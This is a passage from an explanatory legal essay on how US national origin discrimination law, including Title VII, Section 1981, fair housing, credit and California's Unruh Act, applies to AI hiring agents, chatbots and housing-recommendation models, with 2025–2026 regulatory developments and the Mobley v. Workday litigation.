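Blinding also looks better when expectations created the difference between groups. In the training example, if Nigerians are 10% of workers and employers can't tell them from Canadians, employers expect 38.5% of all workers to be trained, which is enough for them to promote people with unclear results. Training becomes worth $16,000 to Nigerians too, and 40% of them train. But if Nigerians are 90% of workers, employers expect only 26.5% to be trained and turn down everyone with an unclear result. The share of Canadians who train then falls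 to 25%.

Coate and Loury considered requiring employers to treat equal test scores equally, but set the rule aside because a regulator would have to see everything that employers see. This is a smaller obstacle with software, because a regulator can run a counterfactual audit on a screening program. However, a program that can't see a name may still infer an applicant's origin from their school or first language.

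## Disparate treatment by national origin in US law

In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or national origin. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Other statutes apply similar rules to contracts, housing and credit, but the Supreme Court has worked out most of the details in employment cases.

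To prove disparate treatment, a plaintiff must show that an employer treated them worse in hiring or in some aspect of a job because of their national origin. The Supreme Court also describes disparate treatment as intentional, for example in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), and it is unclear what intent requires when a language model screens applicants.

### Citizenship, ancestry and accent

Title VII prohibits employment discrimination based on national origin but not citizenship. Farah Manufacturing rejected Cecilia Espinoza under a policy against employing noncitizens. More than 96% of the employees at its San Antonio division had Mexican ancestry, and the worker it hired in her place was a citizen with a Spanish surname. In *Espinoza*, the Court therefore concluded that the company had rejected her because of her citizenship, not her national origin. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing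 that a rule against noncitizens favors people born in the United States because they are citizens from birth. The majority answered that Congress, not the employer, requires immigrants to go through naturalization.

Title VII still protects noncitizens from discrimination by national origin, so an employer can't hire foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background while refusing those of Mexican ancestry. It also prohibits citizenship rules that have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. Since 1986, a separate immigration statute has barred many refusals to hire based on citizenship alone. Under *Espinoza*, an AI agent that rejects everyone without US citizenship is not discriminating by national origin, but one that rejects Nigerian citizens and accepts Canadian ones probably is.

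Section 1981, which dates to 1866, gives everyone in the country the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens." The Supreme Court reads it as a ban on racial discrimination in both private and public contracts. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), a professor who was a US citizen born in Iraq sued a college that had denied him tenure. A lower court had dismissed his Title VII claim because he filed it too late, which left his Section 1981 claim. The college argued that Arabs are Caucasian, and that one Caucasian can't racially discriminate against another.

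In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court examined what "race" meant when Congress passed the law that became Section 1981. Nineteenth-century encyclopedias described Swedes, Greeks, Jews and Arabs as separate races, and members of Congress referred to German and Scandinavian races. The Court held that Section 1981 forbids intentional discrimination because of someone's "ancestry or ethnic characteristics." Al-Khazraji, a professor, could win if he proved that the college had treated him worse because he was born an Arab, but not if it had done so only because of his country of origin or his religion.

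Maral was born in Beirut to an Armenian family and later became a French citizen. Title VII covers her Lebanese birth and her Armenian ancestry, Section 1981 covers only the ancestry, and neither covers her French citizenship as such. If a screening agent marks her down, her Section 1981 claim may depend on whether it did so because of her surname or because of "Beirut" on her résumé. Justice William Brennan warned in *Saint Francis* that the line between ancestry and nation of origin "is not a bright one," because the two often coincide.

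Employers and AI models rarely have direct information about a person's ancestry. In material released on November 19, 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, describes national origin discrimination as including treatment based on a person's accent or on appearing to be of a certain ethnic background. On that reading, guessing someone's origin wrongly does not excuse treating them worse for it. If an agent assumes that a man named Juan from Lima is Mexican and scores him lower for that reason, it has treated him worse because of his perceived origin.

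In a written application, grammar and dialect can indicate national origin, as an accent does in speech, but they can also be evidence of a skill. An agent that marks down unidiomatic English is measuring a required skill when the job is copywriting, but is more likely using English as a proxy for origin when the job is warehouse work. The EEOC has become less explicit about language. According to Mayer Brown's *What Employers Need to Know About "Anti-American" Bias in the Workplace* (2026), a law firm's summary, the agency removed "English only" workplace rules from the examples of national origin discrimination on its web page.

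### A true average is no defense

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, which had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees, took 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's for their pensions because women live longer on average. Men and women who retired at the same age, with the same seniority and salary, got the same monthly pension, but the Department calculated from mortality tables and its own experience that the average woman would collect hers for a few more years. One woman contributed $18,171.40, including interest, while a man in her position would have contributed $12,843.53.

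This was accurate statistical discrimination, and the Department had a better case for it than most employers would. While an employee is still paying in, nobody knows how long she will live, so the Department couldn't find out by asking her.

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that women live longer than men on average but ruled that the Department could not deduct more from their pay for pensions. Title VII forbids discrimination against any individual, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women had taken home smaller paychecks for years and would get nothing for it in retirement. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone it doesn't fit. If a job requires height, for example, an employer can't turn away a tall woman because most women are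 too short.

The Department replied that without the extra charge, men would subsidize women. The Court pointed out that insurance always involves such subsidies. Healthy people help pay for the sick, and single workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. The Department itself charged men and women equally for a death benefit, which is worth less to women because they live longer on average, and had never considered that unfair to them.

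It also argued that it was charging for longevity rather than sex. But it had estimated longevity from sex alone, so its prices tracked sex perfectly and longevity only roughly. An employer would be making the same argument if it said that its agent screens for "expected retention" when the agent inferred retention from applicants' countries of birth.

The Department also could not defend the charge by showing that women's pensions cost more. The law on price discrimination between businesses allows a seller to justify a price difference by a difference in cost, but the Court found no such defense in Title VII. It said that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy by race and national origin too, and that Congress had outlawed classifications by those traits in the same way.

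Title VII forbids treating people differently by national origin in the dealings it covers, even if economists call the practice rational or show that it increases total value. Suppose a company's pay software offers a Nigerian engineer $5,000 less because Nigerians, on average, accept lower offers. The offer would be illegal even if the average were exactly right.

*Manhart* allows some uses of group statistics. An employer may consider the makeup of its whole workforce when it estimates the cost of a pension plan. It may also set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy whatever benefit the open market offers. But under *Arizona v. Norris* (1983), it may not run its own plan that pays women less each month for equal contributions.

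The women in *Manhart* did not get automatic refunds. The Court thought careful administrators could have believed such plans were lawful, and it worried about how sudden liability would affect pension funds. An employer that set pay by national origin today could hardly claim to be unsure whether that was lawful.

### Motive and business reasons

Good intentions don't excuse disparate treatment. Johnson Controls, a battery maker, barred women who could have children from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect children they might conceive. The Supreme Court held in *Johnson Controls* (1991) that a policy that explicitly treats women differently is disparate treatment even without malice. The company's only possible defense was that sex was a "bona fide occupational qualification," a requirement of the job itself. Employers can also use that defense for discrimination by national origin,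 but it is harder to meet than the usual business necessity test.

In its 2025 material, the EEOC rejects three common business reasons for discriminating by national origin: labor costs, customer preferences and stereotypes. Economists would distinguish giving in to customers' prejudice from relying on a stereotype, but the EEOC excuses neither.

In this material, the agency is mainly concerned with employers that prefer foreign workers to Americans. Its examples, as Mayer Brown describes them, include job advertisements that say "H-1B preferred" (the H-1B is a visa for skilled workers) and companies that lay off Americans between assignments more often than visa holders. In one of the recent enforcement cases the firm lists, a resort in Guam agreed to pay over $1.4 million to settle claims that it gave Japanese employees better pay and terms than others, including Americans.

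The visa examples are harder to reconcile with *Espinoza*, because visa status, like citizenship, is a legal status, not a national origin. A preference for H-1B holders would violate Title VII if the employer used it as a cover for preferring, say, Indians. If the employer had no such purpose, the agency would have to rely on the preference's effect on people of American origin, and the federal government has been abandoning such disparate-impact claims.

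### Cause

Title VII forbids employment discrimination "because of" a protected trait, such as national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned workers fired for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court explained that a trait is a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome. An outcome can have many such causes, so an employer can't avoid liability by citing an applicant's weak references if it would have hired him with the same references and a different national origin.

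A counterfactual audit changes a cue to national origin, such as a name, and measures the effect over many applications, while a court usually has to decide what happened to one person. Suppose an agent rejects 40 of 100 applications under Nigerian names, and 30 of the same 100 under Canadian names. If a Nigerian name never helps anyone, it caused 10 of the 40 rejections, and the other 30 applicants would have been rejected anyway. The chance that the name caused any one of the 40 rejections, picked at random, is therefore only one in four. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so with only these rates as evidence, she would fail unless the Nigerian rejection rate were more than double the Canadian one.

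The applicant could get better evidence from her own application. If the agent rejects it in 90% of runs under her name and in 20% under a Canadian one, the name probably made the difference. An expert can run this test only if the employer has kept the same version of the model and the same instructions, and nobody could run it on a human manager.

Under Title VII, a plaintiff can also prove a violation by showing that origin was one motivating factor, although an employer owes no damages if it proves it would have made the same decision anyway. Section 1981 is stricter. The National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* explains that in a case against the cable company Comcast, also from 2020, the Court required plaintiffs to show throughout the lawsuit that the outcome would have been different but for their race. In the example above, the agent's reaction to names might be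 enough to prove a violation of Title VII but not of Section 1981.

### Harm, and who can sue

The harm in a Title VII case can be small. Jatonya Muldrow was a plainclothes sergeant in the intelligence division of the St. Louis police until a new commander replaced her with a man. She kept her rank and pay in her new uniformed job but lost a take-home car and a regular schedule. Lower courts dismissed her lawsuit because they found the change too minor. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), holding that a worker has to show "some harm" to a term or condition of employment, but not significant harm.

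Kearney and colleagues found salary gaps between ethnic groups of at most a little over $400. If an employer used a model with such a gap to set pay, even that difference would probably count as harm. An internal assistant that shows an Indian-born employee in Texas a sum in rupees annoys her but does not change the terms of her job. A lower score may also do no harm. If the cutoff for an interview is 60 and an agent gives Maral 71 instead of 74 because of her surname, an audit would detect the difference, but she would still get the interview.

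Title VII gives majority groups the same protection as minorities, because its text protects each individual and doesn't distinguish between the two. Some lower courts had required White, male or straight plaintiffs to offer extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a lawsuit by a straight woman.

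*Ames* matters for AI because models don't always favor the groups one would expect. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that alignment training increased models' preference for Black and female candidates. If an employer's agent prefers foreign names because of a learned idea of fairness, the Americans it rejects can sue on the same terms as anyone else.

The law also rules out the lower cutoffs that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest for disadvantaged groups. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs by race or national origin. Adding 10 points to every foreign applicant's score on a timed English test, as in the earlier example, would be illegal even if it made the scores more accurate. The employer could instead give every applicant more time.

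### Whether a model's use of origin is intentional

Under *Johnson Controls*, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the employer disliked the protected group. But the employers in that case and in *Manhart* had both chosen to treat women differently, whereas a language model can learn to use national origin without anyone choosing that it should.

Disparate treatment is easy to identify when a person writes an explicit rule and the software carries it out. For example, a landlord might write in the system prompt that applicants from certain countries are risky, or a developer might instruct a scoring program to use country of birth as an input. In *What's in a Name?*, a Stanford Law School study of how language models respond to names, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) call policies explicitly conditioned on a protected trait the prototype of disparate treatment. An employer can't avoid responsibility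 by handing the task to someone else, since Title VII also applies to an employer's agents.

The case is harder when an employer's own audit shows that the agent scores the same résumé lower under a Nigerian name, and the employer keeps using the agent because it saves time. Knowing about an effect does not always amount to intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, nearly all of them men, the Supreme Court held that to show intentional discrimination, lawmakers must have chosen the policy because of its harm to women, not merely in spite of it.

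But the preference in *Feeney* was for veterans, and a woman who had served got it too. The agent in this example treats two applicants differently only because of their names. An employer that knows this and continues is in much the same position as the Department in *Manhart*, which knew that its charges depended on sex and had no wish to hurt women. The argument for intent is therefore strong if the audit shows that the agent reacts to origin itself, but much weaker if it shows only that Nigerians score lower on average, which a neutral requirement could explain.

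After *Ricci*, employers can probably still act on what they learn if the change applies the same rule to everybody. In that case, New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates had done badly and it feared a lawsuit if it used the results. The exam hadn't changed anyone's score according to their race, but the Court held that throwing out the results was itself disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed. Removing names from what an agent sees treats everybody the same way, so it is hard to see who could complain. Raising the scores of Nigerians afterward would be much riskier.

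The hardest case arises when an employer buys a model and never tests it, and nobody knows that it marks down Nigerian names. Salinas and colleagues would not call this disparate treatment, because they define disparate treatment as intentional. They add that a name audit measures the effect of a name rather than race, so the gaps it finds belong under disparate impact. They acknowledge that other legal scholars, including Onwuachi-Willig and Barnes, disagree.

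Their point about names is less persuasive than their point about intention. A manager who rejects every applicant named Lakisha because he assumes they are Black is discriminating by race, using the name as a proxy. The same could be true of a model if its response to a name depends on the race it infers. Tonneau and colleagues found a link between GPT-5.2's guesses about race and its salary advice, which is some evidence of this.

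It remains unclear whether a model's output can meet the intent requirement. The tests in *Manhart* and *Bostock* favor liability because they depend on whether the person would have been treated differently with a different trait, not on what the employer knew. A company is also responsible when one of its managers secretly rejects Nigerians, even if the executives don't know. But that manager knows what he is doing, and a court can attribute his intent to the company. A model may have no comparable intent to attribute. If a difference in output were enough by itself, the word "intentional" in the Court's definition would be redundant. An applicant in this position would usually have a better chance with a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require intent.

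### Disparate impact and the federal retreat

In US law, disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognized the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company required a high school diploma, which excluded many Black workers, and couldn't show that the diploma was relevant to the job. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court extended it from tests and diplomas to supervisors' subjective judgments. It reasoned that a practice adopted without a discriminatory motive can work in the same way as intentional discrimination. The same can be true of an untested AI model.

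An agent that rejects everyone without a degree from an American university applies the same rule to all applicants but excludes a far larger share of those born abroad. The employer then has to show that the requirement is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and it can still lose if a less harmful alternative would work as well. It can defend the degree requirement by showing that it predicts performance, although accuracy was no defense in *Manhart* and can't justify a national origin requirement.

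Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in 2025, led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The order objects that the theory creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to hire by race. The department's announcement describes a much looser test for employers, who would have to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal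 outcome and propose an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

Three weeks later, on June 30, the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents on voluntary affirmative action, not disparate impact. The Supreme Court decisions allowing some affirmative action plans still stand, according to another law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The EEOC's 1978 guidelines on hiring tests were still in place when Bloomberg Government reported on June 22, but the opinion gives the agency a reason to revise or withdraw them.

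A group of former EEOC officials published a reply on July 1, arguing that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination because since 1964 it has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of the statute. On AI, they call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

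The opinion's supporters have a point that the threat of disparate impact lawsuits can pressure employers to discriminate by race. New Haven feared such a lawsuit and discarded a test because of the race of those who passed it. But the Court ruled against the city and left disparate impact in place. The opinion's looser test also has little support in the wording of the statute, which requires a challenged practice to be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

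An Office of Legal Counsel opinion doesn't bind courts or change Title VII. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, and states can enforce their own laws. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government expect the opinion to support a future request that the Supreme Court reconsider *Griggs*. One of them, Stefanie Camfield, has been telling clients that courts are unlikely to hear cases about today's hiring decisions before the president's term ends, and the next administration may return to the old policy.

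Even so, labor economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients have been asking for broad audits of pay, promotion and screening. If disparate treatment requires knowledge, an employer that never tests its AI agent is safer from that claim than one that tests it and does nothing. Disparate impact liability reduces this advantage, because the employer has to justify the result whether or not it tested. Federal agencies no longer bring disparate impact claims, so that pressure now comes only from private lawsuits and the states.

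## Which uses of AI the US rules reach

Congress has forbidden discrimination by national origin in particular kinds of dealings, such as hiring and renting out homes, but the United States has no general ban. The same behavior by an AI system can therefore be illegal in one setting and lawful in another. A landlord may break federal law by relying on a model that gives applicants lower scores for having Nigerian names, but probably no one breaks the law if the same model suggests worse restaurants to users with those names.

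| Dealing | Federal law | Who can be liable | Covers citizenship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Employers with at least 15 workers, employment agencies, unions | No |
| Hiring and firing | 8 U.S.C. 1324b | Employers with at least 4 workers | Yes, for some people |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | Landlords, sellers, brokers, mortgage lenders, advertisers | No |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders and those who regularly arrange loans | No |
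| Federally funded programs | Title VI | Recipients of the money, such as universities and state agencies | No |
| Contracts | Section 1981 | Private and public parties to a contract | Courts disagree |
| Public accommodations | Title II | Hotels, restaurants, theaters, gas stations | No |

Where a rule doesn't prohibit discrimination by citizenship, a decision-maker still can't use citizenship as a cover for discriminating by national origin. For example, a landlord may ask every applicant for proof of immigration status, but may not ask only those with foreign names.

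The immigration statute in the second row, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, fills part of the gap that *Espinoza* left. It protects American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents from employers who fire or refuse to hire them because of their citizenship status. It doesn't cover pay, and it doesn't help someone on a temporary work visa whose employer prefers citizens.

Lenders have more freedom to consider citizenship and immigration status. Under the official commentary on the federal credit rules, refusing someone credit because they are not a US citizen is not automatically national origin discrimination. A lender may also treat a longtime permanent resident differently from a student on a temporary visa, because immigration status can affect the chance of repayment.

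Section 1981 forbids discrimination based on ancestry but not on a particular nationality, and courts disagree about whether it protects noncitizens as a group. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987), a bank had refused a credit card to an Indian citizen living legally in the United States because he was not an American. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that Section 1981 does not forbid private companies to do this. The appeals court for New York disagreed in 1998. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the appeals court for California held that the statute also protects American citizens from an employer that prefers visa holders. If a lender's AI agent turned Maral down for not being an American, she would have a stronger claim in Brooklyn than in Houston, where she lives.

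### Credit and housing rules in 2026

Congress has left these statutes alone, but federal agencies have been removing disparate impact from the regulations that implement them.

In credit, the change took effect on July 21, 2026, under a rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published on April 22. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule deletes every reference to disparate impact from Regulation B, the main credit regulation. If a bank's model rejects everyone with less than five years of American credit history, which excludes most recent immigrants, the bank no longer has to justify that requirement under the regulation. The bank would still break the law if its model counted a Nigerian name against an applicant.

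The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, and three other organizations sued the bureau in May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file briefs until January 12, 2027, the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports. According to the blog, the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court, and the bureau may well win there because the credit statute lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims.

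The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. The plan was still a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) issued a notice extending it to the department's Title VI regulations, which apply to the programs HUD funds. The Justice Department had already removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025.

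The two housing proposals would have different effects. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so tenants could still bring them if HUD deleted its regulation. Under Title VI, the Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can sue only over intentional discrimination, so if the agencies stopped pursuing unintentional effects, nobody else could.

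Some states intend to fill the gap. In September, fourteen state attorneys general stated in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. NFHA (2026), the fair housing group suing over the credit rule, welcomed the guidance.

### Whether a general chatbot falls under any of these laws

OpenAI is not the employer, landlord or lender of the people who use ChatGPT. When ChatGPT suggests a salary to a user, no employer has made a decision, so Title VII doesn't apply. Title VII also covers employment agencies, meaning anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, paid or not. A chatbot that matches users with openings might fit that definition, but one that only gives advice doesn't.

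Congress wrote Title II's list of public accommodations in 1964 and included only physical places. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber sued, alleging that AOL had let other users harass Muslims in its chat rooms. A federal court in Virginia ruled that a chat room is not a "place of public accommodation" because it is not a physical establishment. By the same reasoning, a chatbot isn't one either. AOL also won under Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Section 230 would probably help a chatbot company less, because the chatbot writes its own replies.

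Section 1981 is the federal law most likely to apply when a chatbot treats users differently because of their ancestry. People who use a chatbot accept its terms of service, and many pay for it, so they have a contract with the company. Since 1991 the statute has covered a contract's benefits as well as its formation. If a chatbot gave a Lebanese-born customer worse answers because of her Armenian ancestry, she could argue that she wasn't getting what other customers get for the same $20 a month. But she would have to prove that the discrimination was intentional and that her ancestry, not just her birth in Lebanon, caused it.

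California's Unruh Civil Rights Act goes much further. It entitles everyone in the state to full and equal services "in all business establishments of every kind whatsoever." The protected traits include ancestry, national origin, citizenship, primary language and immigration status. A customer who wins can collect at least $4,000 for each violation.

The act also applies online. The terms of service of Square, a payments company, barred bankruptcy lawyers, and one such lawyer, Robert White, read them on its website and left without signing up. In *White v. Square* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled that someone who visits a site intending to use the service, and finds terms that exclude him, can sue without first agreeing to them. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman complained that she had missed life insurance ads because Facebook let advertisers exclude women and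 older people, and because its own algorithm used age and gender to decide who saw an ad. A state appeals court allowed her case to go ahead and held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook at that stage.

Under the Unruh Act, as in *Manhart*, an accurate group average is a weak defense for charging members of that group more. The dating app Tinder charged users over 30 more for its premium service, on the theory that younger people have less money. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court held that this pricing, as alleged, violated the act. The translation app in the earlier pricing example therefore couldn't offer Vietnamese citizens in Los Angeles a lower price than Norwegian citizens there, though it could charge different prices in Norway and Vietnam.

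Outside disability cases, the act requires a customer to prove intentional discrimination. Intent is easier to show when a system uses age and gender as inputs, as Facebook's allegedly did, than when a language model has picked up an association that nobody chose. The act also doesn't require a business to provide services in languages other than English, beyond what other laws require. A chatbot company could therefore offer only English without violating the act, but it might violate the act if it offered Arabic and deliberately gave worse service in it.

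### Companies that supply hiring software

Employers that screen applicants with AI usually buy the system from a vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in San Francisco is considering when the vendor is also liable. Workday's software scores and ranks applicants for employers. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it and that all of them rejected him. The case includes claims of discrimination based on race, age, disability and sex, but not national origin.

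In July 2024, the court ruled that Mobley could sue Workday as the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited anyone.

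The court compared Workday to a spreadsheet program, whose maker isn't responsible if an employer uses it to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The court used the same distinction in May 2025, when it let applicants aged 40 and over pursue their age claims together (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). The group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, not those whom employers screened out with their own criteria. In a national-origin case, an employer that set the software to reject foreign degrees would itself be responsible for that rule. If Workday's model had learned to mark down foreign names, Workday could be liable as well.

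Workday lost several rulings in 2026. In March, the court held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to the trade publication HR Dive. On June 22, it refused to dismiss the claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were, but the court held that a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own conduct, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Applicants who live outside California can also use the state's law because they allege that Workday builds and runs the software at its California headquarters. In early July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age ruling, according to Law360's case timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

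But the applicants have had trouble getting evidence. In May, the court ruled that Workday's tests for bias in one of its tools were confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In July, it found that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, which sits in separate accounts that Workday may not freely enter. Without the tests or the data, outsiders can't easily learn how a screening model responds to names.

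The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminates. In November, Workday asked the court to split the age-discrimination group of more than 15,000 members into individual lawsuits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

### Language models as real estate agents

The Fair Housing Act has long forbidden steering, which means guiding home seekers toward or away from neighborhoods because of a protected trait. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models steer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, played a real estate agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York and recommended five zip codes to a buyer moving from out of state. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or did not mention race. Some prompts added what the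 buyer wanted, such as good schools or nightlife, and some of those also asked the model to infer the buyer's priorities first. The study collected 20,160 sets of recommendations.

For each group, the researchers correlated how often a model recommended a zip code with the share of its residents who belonged to the buyer's group. With race alone in the prompt, Mistral's recommendations to Black buyers in Los Angeles had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of Black residents. Across all models, cities, groups and prompts, the study reports that 63 of 252 correlations were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 13. Of the 63, 50 were positive, meaning the model recommended zip codes more often when more of their residents belonged to the buyer's group, and 13 were negative. Nine of the negative correlations were in Houston, seven of them for Hispanic buyers.

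The correlations are weaker evidence of steering than they appear, because each one describes a single group. A model that recommended the same mostly White suburbs to everyone would seem to steer White buyers toward White areas. Direct comparisons between buyers are more convincing. When a family in Chicago wanted a quiet area with good schools and parks, GPT-4o and Claude recommended mostly Black, often poorer zip codes on the South Side to Black buyers. They recommended mainly the North Side to White and Hispanic buyers and to those whose race the prompt didn't mention. When buyers instead wanted to stay within a budget and a 30-minute commute, steering mostly disappeared, except in Houston.

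A brokerage whose agents passed on such recommendations would risk liability for disparate treatment. HUD's regulations forbid restricting a person's choice of home "by word or conduct" because of race or national origin, and they don't limit this ban to licensed brokers. The Fair Housing Act could therefore cover a general chatbot that gives advice on neighborhoods, even though Title VII doesn't cover its salary advice. Zillow already has an app inside ChatGPT, so the advice and the listings can appear in one conversation. Samad and colleagues tested race, not country of origin, and used models that are now old, but a model that associates some neighborhoods with Black buyers may well associate other neighborhoods with Koreans or Salvadorans.

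### Colorado and the constitutional objections

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The definition covered unlawful differences in both treatment and impact, and the protected traits included national origin and limited proficiency in English. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on free speech and equal protection grounds.

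The free-speech argument starts from the fact that a chatbot produces text. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its public accommodations law to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because they would express messages she disagreed with. A developer could argue that it expresses views through its model, that each reply is as customized as a wedding website, and that a duty to remove "discrimination" from replies lets the state dictate the content of replies on contested subjects.

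The designer in *303 Creative* was willing to work for gay customers and objected only to certain messages, whereas a chatbot that explains fission to a Canadian but not to an Iranian treats two customers differently over the same message. It is also unclear whether a developer expresses anything through sentences that no employee wrote or read. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The free-speech argument is weaker still for screening. The Supreme Court observed in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without being a regulation of speech, and a rejection score is more like that sign than like the wedding website in *303 Creative*.

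The equal-protection argument concerns duties to prevent unequal results. The Constitution requires a very strong justification before a government may classify people by race or national origin. HUD, in its August notice, and the Justice Department, in its opinion on hiring, argue that liability for unintended disparities pushes organizations to classify people this way. Colorado's definition covered such disparities. It also exempted efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, which opponents could also challenge. However, a company can often reduce a disparity without classifying anyone, by hiding names or dropping an unnecessary requirement. The argument also doesn't apply to a rule that a model must give the same answer regardless of a person's origin.

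The court had not ruled on these arguments when Colorado repealed the law on May 14, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the replacement, which drops the duty of care and the required risk assessments. From January 1, 2027, a company that uses automated technology to help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or insurance, must tell people in advance. After an unfavorable decision, it has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The new law doesn't cover systems that only provide information, so most chatbot advice is exempt.

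Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem. Colorado's older antidiscrimination laws still apply, and the new law divides liability under them between developer and deployer according to fault. The new law could still be delayed, because the order that paused enforcement of the first law also covers any replacement until two weeks after the court rules on the injunction request xAI said it would file.

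Other states have kept or added rules on hiring. Mills reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and that in October Connecticut barred employers from citing the software as a defense against a discrimination claim. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not national origin, and the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective.

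### Distinctions the law requires

Some federal rules require companies to treat people differently by nationality. Under export controls, giving certain technical information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a license. The Commerce Department, which controls most commercial technology, considers the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department, which controls military technology, considers every citizenship the person has ever held. If Maral took an engineering job in Houston on a work visa, a commercial design shared with her there would count as an export to France, and a missile design would count as an export to both France and Lebanon.

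If she had a green card, neither rule would apply to her. Export controls treat permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum the same as American citizens. Employers often miss this and advertise for citizens only or ask foreign-born staff for extra papers. This violates 8 U.S.C. 1324b, which allows discrimination by citizenship only where a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

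General Motors made this kind of mistake when it merged its export check with the separate check that new employees may work in the United States. It required permanent residents to produce an unexpired foreign passport, although they can prove their right to work with other documents and need no export license. In April 2023, the company agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties to settle the Justice Department's claims. An AI agent told "we handle export-controlled technology, so check nationality" could easily repeat the error. It would be safer to ask every new employee in a controlled job whether they belong to any of the exempt groups, without asking which one, and to ask about nationality only if the answer is no.

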